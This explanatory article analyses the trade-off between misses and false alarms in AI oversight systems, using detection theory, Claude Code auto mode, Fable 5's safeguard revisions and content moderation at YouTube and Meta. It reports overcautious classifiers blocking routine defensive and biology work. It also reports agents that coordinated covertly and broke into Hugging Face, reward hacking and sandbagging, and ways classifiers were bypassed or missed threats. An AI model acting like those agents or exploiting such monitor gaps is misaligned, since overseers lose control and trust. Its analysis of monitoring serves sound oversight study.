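# How hardening AI oversight against missed threats produces false alarms

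## Misses, false alarms and what it means to harden an oversight system

AI oversight systems watch AI models at work and respond when a model appears to do something dangerous. Developers use them to monitor chatbots, models in training, and agents, which are models that act through software by running commands, editing files and sending messages, often for hours with no person watching. Much of this monitoring is automated because there is too much for people to read. When the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated a single incident in 2026, it had about 1,300 agent transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026).

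An oversight system can make two kinds of error. It can fail to flag a real threat, which is a miss or false negative, or it can flag a harmless case, which is a false alarm or false positive. Misses get most of the attention, and the incident that METR investigated began with one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand through a message board unknown to OpenAI's employees, and that the company had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". OpenAI then widened its monitoring and tightened its response. Hardening means making changes such as these to an oversight system to reduce misses, and it usually causes some false alarms.

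### From observation to response

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because Anthropic has published the design of its automatic check along with error rates. The agent originally asked the user to approve each command and file change. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead. The classifier is a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check, while shell commands, web fetches and changes outside the project folder go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its individual requests to run something), but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. The choice of inputs affects the errors. A trial version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions,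 but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Other systems observe more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes after the Hugging Face break-in, starting with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token it produces. For long-running sessions, OpenAI has used a monitor that reads the whole trajectory (the full sequence of steps), because steps that look innocent individually can be dangerous together.

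The detector assigns a suspicion score to whatever it receives, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The threshold can also be set in words. The first stage of auto mode's two-stage classifier outputs only a yes or a no, and Anthropic adjusted how readily it blocks with a final instruction to "err on the side of blocking". Some checks, called tripwires, have no score. A tripwire is a fixed condition that raises an alarm or triggers a response as soon as something meets it. Claude Code's deny rules work this way, and the software applies them before the classifier runs.

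After an alarm, the system can log the case for later, alert somebody, escalate it (pass it to a person or a more careful reviewer), block the action or stop the whole job. Most real systems combine several of these. Auto mode blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent, which can then look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands over to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's layers of escalation, which are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

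### Counting the errors

Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, of which 20 are real threats, and an oversight system flags 65 of the 1,000. All the figures here are invented.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (caught) | 49 (false alarms) | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 (misses) | 931 (correctly passed) | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real threats that the system flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real threats, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, here 2%. Because threats are so rare, about three in four alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%.

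Computer security has used the same quantities for decades. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), wrote I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. The detection rate is then P(A|I), the probability of an alarm given an intrusion, and the false-alarm rate is P(A|¬I), the probability of an alarm given no intrusion. Precision is P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, which Axelsson called the Bayesian detection rate. The false-alarm rate (5% in the table) is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false (75%). Even Axelsson, after defining "false alarm rate" carefully, uses it for the second quantity when discussing what a security officer can tolerate.

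The operator of a live system sees the flagged cases, but the misses stay hidden among hundreds of unflagged actions until an incident or an audit reveals them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block by the classifier, and cites this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. A count of blocks can't establish either point, because it doesn't separate caught threats from false alarms. To separate them, someone has to label cases by hand. Anthropic based its original estimate of the miss rate on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, which employees had either denied at the time or flagged afterwards, and its false-alarm estimate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

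A low false-alarm rate per action can also mean a high rate per session. Auto mode's complete check had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action. If false alarms are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions of that kind has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block.

Some alarms are correct but require no action. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the system. The monitor was right to flag the provoked misbehaviour, but there was no attack to contain. Such alarms take up reviewers' time much as false alarms do, and they can contribute to alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly after many alarms that needed no action. A better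 detector could reduce false alarms, but it would still flag red-team exercises. Labelling those sessions as tests could spare reviewers the work of checking them.

### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, explains why reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. The suspicion scores of all harmless actions can be drawn as a bell curve, and the scores of all real threats as a second bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless actions look alarming and some threats look ordinary. The threshold is a vertical line through the overlap. Harmless actions to the right of the line are false alarms, and threats to the left are misses.

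The invented table fits this picture if the two curves have the same width and their centres are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The threshold is then 1.64 standard deviations above the average harmless score. Lowering it to 0.84 raises the detection rate from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Out of the same 1,000 actions, the system now catches 19 threats instead of 16, and false alarms rise from 49 to 196. Raising the threshold to the centre of the threat curve would cut false alarms to about six but let half of the threats through.

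The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every such pair, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing, to the top right corner, where it flags everything. A detector that flags at random produces a straight diagonal line between these corners, and a good detector's curve bows above that line towards the top left.

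Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. To put it on a different curve, the operator has to change its discrimination, which is how well the detector separates threats from harmless cases regardless of the threshold. Suppose the operator of the invented system improved the detector until the centres of the bell curves were 3.3 standard deviations apart. The system could then catch 19 of the 20 threats with the original 49 false alarms. Lowering the threshold and improving the detector both cut misses from four to one, so an operator who counts only misses cannot tell which change was made.

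Comparing detectors therefore requires knowing both error rates, or holding one fixed and comparing the other. Hall and Thompson held the false-alarm rate at 5% when they tested AI models as auditors of agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. At that rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding a capability). An auditor's trade-off between misses and false alarms can thus differ considerably between kinds of threat, and its overall detection rate depends on the mix of threats in the test. Hall and Thompson also found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sift through.

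In Anthropic's figures for auto mode, the classifier's quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage, which reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The extra reasoning seems to have made the classifier somewhat better at telling dangerous actions from ordinary ones. If the scores for the two kinds of action follow bell curves of equal width, raising the first stage's threshold far enough to reach 0.4% false alarms would have pushed misses to about 41%. This estimate is rough because the test had only 52 dangerous actions, so the difference in misses between the first stage alone and both stages together comes to five or six cases.

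It is less clear whether a later change to auto mode improved the classifier's discrimination or only made it block more. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic threats, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Anthropic reports that misses across the test attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. This information could well improve discrimination, since sending code to a private repository is routine and sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. But the published account gives no false-alarm rates from before and after the change, and a classifier that simply blocked more of everything would also have missed less. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, however, the new version caught about half of those it used to miss and missed about 2% of those it used to catch.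 Lowering the threshold without changing the scores could only add alarms, so the scores must have changed, unless the new misses were random variation between runs.

Some detectors barely distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of an earlier auto mode on 128 constructed scenarios. Of 253 actions, the system correctly blocked 27, missed 115, wrongly blocked 22 and correctly passed 89. Its detection rate was 19% and its false-alarm rate was 20%, so on these scenarios a block carried practically no information about whether the action was dangerous. Many actions skip the classifier, but that was not the only cause, because the rates were about 30% and 32% among the 160 actions that should have gone to it. The scenarios were not ordinary traffic, and auto mode has changed since. But when a detector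 performs like this, moving its threshold to catch more dangerous actions produces as many extra false alarms as catching them by random blocking would.

### Four ways of hardening

Lowering the threshold is the easiest step, often requiring a change to just one setting or one sentence in a classifier's instructions. It doesn't change how well the system distinguishes threats from harmless activity, so catching more threats also means raising more false alarms, and the system's ROC curve shows how many.

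Operators can also add detectors, or run existing ones over previously unmonitored activity. OpenAI did the latter after the Hugging Face break-in. It had not monitored every training and evaluation run that used tools, and it now requires monitoring on all such runs for its more capable models. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A new detector can improve discrimination if it picks up something the others don't, but it also adds its own false alarms. Wider coverage produces more false alarms even at the same false-alarm rate, because the detectors check more harmless cases.

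A third step is to penalise misses. A manager may discipline an analyst who let a threat pass, or a developer may train a monitoring model with a heavier penalty for misses than for false alarms. Either way, the reviewer starts to flag on weaker suspicion. This works much like lowering the threshold, except that nobody has chosen the new threshold.

Automating the response to alarms reduces the damage a threat can do before it is stopped, without changing the detector. But a false alarm then causes a spurious intervention, such as a block, shutdown or report when there is no threat. OpenAI's August procedure gave its teams half an hour to clear a flag before they were to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI was automatically stopping research jobs whenever monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞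 (2026). If the detection is wrong, the job stops before anyone can check the alarm.

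## Lowering the alarm threshold after a missed threat

After missing a threat, an operator can lower the alarm threshold within minutes and will usually catch more threats. Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common threats are and how much harm a missed threat or a false alarm does. An operator who knows these quantities can calculate the best threshold.

### The cost-minimising threshold

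Suppose a detector measures x, such as a suspicion score, for an action. The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of observing x if the action is a threat, divided by the probability of observing x if the action is harmless. If L is 5, a threat is five times as likely as a harmless action to produce x, and if L is 0.2, it is one-fifth as likely. Let p be the base rate, M the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm.

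Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the action is a threat once the detector has observed x:

odds = (p / (1 − p)) × L

Letting the action pass has an expected cost of M times the probability that it is a threat. Flagging it has an expected cost of F times the probability that it is harmless. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever the odds of a threat exceed F / M. Substituting the first formula and rearranging gives the rule:

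raise an alarm when L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

The threshold rises when threats are rare, because the first factor is then large, and falls when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because the second factor is then small.

Suppose that one action in 100,000 is a threat and that a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm. The first factor is 99,999 and the second is one millionth, so the threshold is about 0.1. The operator should flag an action even if the detector's observation is nearly ten times as likely to come from a harmless action as from a threat. Among actions right at the threshold, about one in a million is a threat, and the false alarms needed to catch it are together as bad as missing it.

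This is the strongest case for hardening, and a missed threat could plausibly do a million times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes one minute of a user's time, a million of them take about eight years of one person's working time. A serious cyberattack can easily do more harm than that, and a biological attack could do far more.

The rule can produce very low thresholds. In the invented detector described earlier, the bell curves for harmless actions and threats were about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If one action in 100,000 is a threat, the best settings for that detector are as follows.

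| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold (L) | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 38% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 11% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.5% | 62% |

If ten of a million actions are threats, the detector in the first row raises about 376,000 false alarms and misses 0.15 threats on average at its lowered threshold. At its original threshold, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise 50,000 false alarms but miss two threats. If each miss counts as a million false alarms, the total is about 2.05 million false alarms at the original threshold and about 530,000 at the lowered one.

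### The cost of one more false alarm

The weak premise in that calculation is that the 376,000th false alarm does no more harm than the first. A reviewer can check ten alarms a day properly but not a thousand, and users who put up with an occasional block may abandon the tool if it blocks them every hour. Some may move to a tool with weaker monitoring, where the original operator can no longer catch any threats.

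If the harm per false alarm changes with the number of false alarms, F in the rule has to be the harm from the next one. Suppose that in the invented system, once the detector flags more than 10% of harmless actions, each further false alarm does ten times as much harm. A miss is then only as bad as 100,000 further false alarms, and the best threshold is the one in the table's second row, where the detector flags about 11% of harmless actions instead of 38% but misses 11% of threats instead of 1.5%. A tenfold mistake in estimating a constant F would shift the best threshold just as far, and I doubt that many operators could justify an estimate to within a factor of ten.

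M is also uncertain. It should include only the loss an alarm would prevent, which is small if the alarm comes too late or nobody acts on it.

### Why thresholds ratchet down

Even the best threshold lets some threats through. In the table's first row, a company whose agents take 20 million actions should expect about three misses, so a single miss is no reason to change the threshold. A miss justifies a lower threshold if it shows that threats are more common or more damaging than the operator had assumed. If the estimated base rate doubles, the best threshold roughly halves. Similarly, a long period in which careful audits find no threats should lead the operator to raise the threshold.

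Operators face much more pressure to prevent misses than to prevent false alarms. A miss is a single event with a date and often a victim, and investigators can usually find out who chose the threshold. Engineers can then replay the missed case to confirm that a lower threshold catches it. False alarms are spread over thousands of people who lose a few minutes each, and most of them never complain. If no threat gets through after the change, the lower threshold appears to have worked, although when threats are rare, often none would have occurred anyway. Operators therefore tend to lower the threshold after each miss and leave it there.

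A developer that has lowered its alarm threshold can raise it again when paying customers notice the false alarms. Anthropic faced pressure both to lower the threshold and to raise it with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026 and whose safeguards it revised repeatedly over the next three months.

### The safety margin at launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers screened Fable 5's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also screened for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received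 a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

The classifiers had a deliberately low threshold, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifiers block even though Anthropic knows they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. It was so large that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

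Anthropic's reasons fit the cost rule well, although the company published no estimates of p, F or M. It judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so M was very large. The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduced F, because users lost less by getting an answer from that model than by getting a refusal. Anthropic also argued that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Fable 5 had not launched.

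But F was not low for everyone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a flagged request sent through the model's programming interface failed unless the developer had set up a fallback. An interruption could also ruin a longer task. In the benchmark results in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5 scored zero on every task in OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and AutomationBench (business workflows) where its safeguards intervened.

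Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it puts a ceiling on the total disruption but is not a false-alarm rate. The rate also varies widely between users. Someone drafting contracts might never see a fallback, while a security specialist might see them all day. The security publication CSO reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, had routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics rerouted to the older model. These false alarms also harmed safety by hindering people who defend systems against attack.

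Whether a block counts as a mistake depends on what the classifier is supposed to catch. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), which they should also block.
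- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and incident response, which the classifiers are not meant to block.

Lee's blocked tasks appear to belong in the last category, so they were errors by Anthropic's own standard. Although an authorised penetration tester is equally harmless, Anthropic intends to block their work and doesn't count that as a false positive.

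Anthropic reported that in 410 test runs where the model tried to exploit flaws in a browser component, its cyber safeguards flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns. Every run was an attempt at exploitation, so the test could not reveal false alarms. According to the system card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards.

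A smaller dispute in launch week concerned Anthropic's restriction on help with developing frontier language models, which it had at first imposed without telling the users affected. It estimated that the restriction would apply to about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it made the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers to respond to new threats. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's announcement that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in cybersecurity and biology. Users could then at least spot mistaken blocks and complain about them.

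### The June bypass and the new classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

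According to Anthropic, the miss was minor. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the miss itself did almost no damage and, under the cost rule, is no reason to lower the threshold.

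The miss had serious consequences for Anthropic, though, because it took the company's most capable models off the market for almost three weeks. The consequences of a miss for an operator include the reactions of governments and customers, which can be far out of proportion to the harm. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute had also found a way past the cyber safeguards on single questions, within a few hours of getting access. Anthropic described that result in the system card and released the model anyway. It hardened the system after the Amazon report led to a government order.

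Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report, and this blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That rate covers only a known technique the classifier was trained to catch, so it doesn't show how much better the classifier became at catching anything else. Government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong, which makes it even harder to tell how much protection the change added.

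Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. A security vulnerability is a kind of bug, so a request to find one can look much like a request to debug a program. The new classifier's threshold was in a region where the two bell curves overlap heavily.

Developers soon reported that ordinary programming tasks triggered the fallback, and *False Positives*, an article on the news site IT-Daily, collected their reports. In some cases Fable 5 switched to Opus when asked to scan source code for unused lines. People writing low-level software in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could set off a block. Both are common programming terms, and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword. Because these reports come from people with a reason to complain,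 they indicate what kinds of false alarm occurred but not how often.

These false alarms were more visible than most because users saw a notice at each fallback. Users could also take their work to a competitor. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) doesn't say how many left, but it reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

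### The biology update in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 could now help with everyday health questions, lab results and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

An 85% reduction means the new classifier flags about 15 requests for every 100 the old one flagged. If none of the requests it stopped flagging was dangerous, at most about 15% of the original fallbacks were justified. The real share was probably much lower, because the remaining fallbacks include requests from legitimate researchers.

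A reduction this large could come from a higher threshold, a narrower scope or better discrimination, and Anthropic describes elements of all three. Its diagram shows the boundary moving so that more harmless requests are permitted, as they would be with a higher threshold. Its staff also rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that defines what to block, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses. They then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules, and Anthropic says it became better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones.

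Blocking a narrower range of requests probably explains much of the drop. At launch, the classifier came close to blocking biology as a whole topic, which a classifier can do accurately without being able to recognise a dangerous request. To exempt harmless biology, it had to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, a finer distinction than recognising the topic.

The 85% figure is compatible with either a large or a negligible effect on misses. Suppose the launch classifier flagged 95% of harmless biology questions, and Anthropic cut this to about 14% purely by raising the threshold. The miss rate would rise from almost zero to about 8% if the bell curves were 2.5 standard deviations apart, but to only 0.2% if they were 4 apart. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate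 for either version.

### The cyber update in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with revised cyber safeguards. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Anthropic said part of the reduction came from now allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in software. The safeguards still blocked penetration testing, writing exploits and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

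The same announcement describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. Some of Fable 5's blocks on vulnerability searches were intended, and they disappeared because Anthropic changed its policy. They count as interventions but, by this definition, not as false positives.

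The new policy also changed what counts as a miss. In June, finding software vulnerabilities was much of the behaviour that led to the export controls. In September, Anthropic allowed everyone to use a more capable model to find such vulnerabilities in source code. When the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, the model identified known vulnerabilities and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic recorded this as permitted behaviour.

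Scope was only part of the explanation. To measure false alarms on work it had always meant to allow, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Its classifiers got the maximum score on a test set of harmful cyber requests, and it withstood an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. A higher threshold would also have reduced blocks on defensive work, but it should have let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it in fact chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, apparently meaning wider than Opus 5's.

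Together, these results suggest that better discrimination is the most likely explanation for at least part of the improvement. They are still weak evidence about rare misses, because a classifier can get a perfect score on a test even if it has become worse on harder cases. In another Gray Swan test, the attacker got useful information on none of 100 harmful queries and on two of 100 dual-use ones. Even a perfect score on 100 independent queries is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. The August biology announcement included no comparable test.

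## Content moderation: what happened when platforms moved their removal thresholds

Social media companies have been trading misses against false alarms for longer than AI developers, and in far more cases. Their detectors scan posts for violations such as nudity, harassment and terrorist propaganda, and the companies remove many of the flagged posts automatically. In 2020 YouTube lowered its threshold for removal, and in 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised its threshold. Both companies published figures from before and after the change. Other things changed at the same time, including staffing at YouTube and the rules themselves at Meta, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the threshold.

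### YouTube's wider net in 2020

YouTube normally used machine learning to flag potentially harmful videos for human reviewers, who cleared millions of them each quarter. When the covid-19 pandemic kept reviewers at home, the company had two options, which it described in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the automated systems remove videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the second, "because responsibility is our top priority". It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

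Skipping human review had much the same effect as lowering the detectors' score thresholds, even if YouTube left those thresholds unchanged. A video that would previously have been flagged for a reviewer could now be removed without one.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | more than 11 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
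| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

The removal counts come from BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*, and the appeal and reinstatement counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. In the two categories where YouTube had accepted lower accuracy, removals more than tripled. Child safety became the most common reason for removal, with 3.8 million videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

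YouTube clearly removed more harmless videos than before, but the number is very uncertain because uploaders contested fewer than 3% of removals in each quarter. If the contested removals were typical, a quarter of all removals were wrong before the change and half after it, and about four in five of the additional removals were mistakes. If uploaders appealed every mistake, only about 2% of the additional removals were wrong. The true share is probably well above 2%, because reviewers used to clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

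### What appeals can measure

Suppose uploaders appeal 3% of removals and win half of those appeals, which is close to YouTube's second quarter, and that YouTube decides every appeal correctly. If 10% of all removals were wrong, uploaders appealed 15% of the wrong removals and 1.7% of the correct ones. If 50% were wrong, they appealed 3% of each. The published figures fit both cases equally well. Choosing between them requires knowing how much more likely uploaders are to appeal a wrong removal than a correct one.

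Many uploaders had little reason to appeal. Axios reported that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also decided not to issue strikes, its penalties against a channel, for unreviewed removals unless it was very confident of a violation. This made each false alarm less harmful, but it probably also led fewer uploaders to appeal.

The number of successful appeals also depends on the appeals process, because a platform that makes appealing easier will reverse more decisions even if it makes no more mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years under the EU law that gives users a right to challenge them. The number also depends on what platforms count. In June 2020, YouTube revised its counting rules so that its total included only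 appeals against video removals.

Uploaders appeal removals, so their appeals don't reveal harmful videos that were left up. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, says Tumblr also records appeals from people who reported a post. Those appeals can reveal a miss, but only if someone noticed the post and reported it. YouTube's account of 2020 includes no estimate of how many harmful videos would have stayed up under the normal process, so the benefit of its lower removal threshold is even less certain than the harm from wrongful removals.

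Random samples avoid most of these problems. A platform can have people relabel a sample of its removals, including ones that nobody contested, to estimate precision. It can also label a sample of what users see to estimate how much harmful content gets through. Meta publishes both kinds of estimate.

### Meta's higher threshold in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who wrote that using automated systems to scan for every kind of violation had produced "too many mistakes". Meta had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024. Leaving out its action against large spam attacks, it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%.

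Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required more than one layer of review before removing content. It switched off systems that made too many mistakes and gave other classifiers additional signals. For less severe violations, it relied more on users to report a post before it acted. Meta also narrowed its rule on hateful conduct, allowing some statements about immigration and gender that it used to remove. Any effect of the higher thresholds is therefore mixed with the effects of better detectors, narrower coverage and looser rules.

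Wrongful removals in the United States fell by half within a quarter. By the summer they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta first published worldwide figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

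The 75% fall in mistakes looks much larger than the rise in precision, from somewhere between 80% and 90% to about 91%, partly because the first figure is for the United States and the precision figures are for the world. A platform can also cut mistakes just by removing less. If it goes from 100 removals with 15 mistakes to 50 removals with 4, mistakes fall by almost three-quarters while precision rises only from 85% to 92%. Even after the improvement, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

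According to EMARKETER, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, and its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. Avoided mistakes can't easily explain the whole fall in hateful conduct removals. If two in ten of the 7.4 million removals had been wrong, eliminating every mistake would have reduced the total by about 1.5 million, but it fell by 4 million. Unless this category had a far higher error rate than average, or people posted less of such material, Meta left up at least 2.5 million posts that it would once have removed correctly. The new rule permits some of these posts, so Meta no longer counts them as misses, just as Anthropic stopped counting vulnerability searches once it had decided to allow them.

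### Whether more harmful content got through

Meta measures missed violations by prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are of violating content. Prevalence barely changed in most categories after January 2025. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
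|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December estimate) | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher (no figure in the announcement) | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Worldwide, under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
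| Q4 2025 | Stable, apart from a bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | Worldwide, about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram (first-half average) | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first two quarters of 2025 provide the best evidence that Meta missed more violations as it tried to reduce mistaken removals. Views of violating content rose in both quarters, and Meta attributed part of the first increase and all of the second to that effort, despite having a strong incentive to present its new policy as having no downside. The first increase was only two or three views per 10,000, but that was more than a third of the original level.

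From the third quarter on, the series is much harder to interpret. Meta retrained the reviewers who label its samples, so the 0.20% of late 2025 isn't comparable with the 0.09% of the spring. Prevalence also rises when people post or share more violent material, even if the detectors miss the same proportion of it. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which may shift the figures again. Social Media Today also reported that the number of Meta's moderators for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in Meta's next report.

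Meta's supporters could reasonably point to the other categories, where prevalence stayed roughly flat. That would be expected if the old thresholds were so low that the last few million removals were mostly mistakes, because raising the thresholds would then save many harmless posts and let through few harmful ones. But Meta measures prevalence against its current rules, so posts that the rules began to allow in January 2025 don't count towards it. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That count of comments isn't directly comparable with Meta's prevalence figure, which is a share of views, and both organisations have a stake in the result.

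When platforms rely on users' reports, detection also depends on how easy reporting is. In November 2026, Meta avoided an EU fine by promising to simplify reporting. The EU's technology chief, quoted in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026), said people had previously needed up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content.

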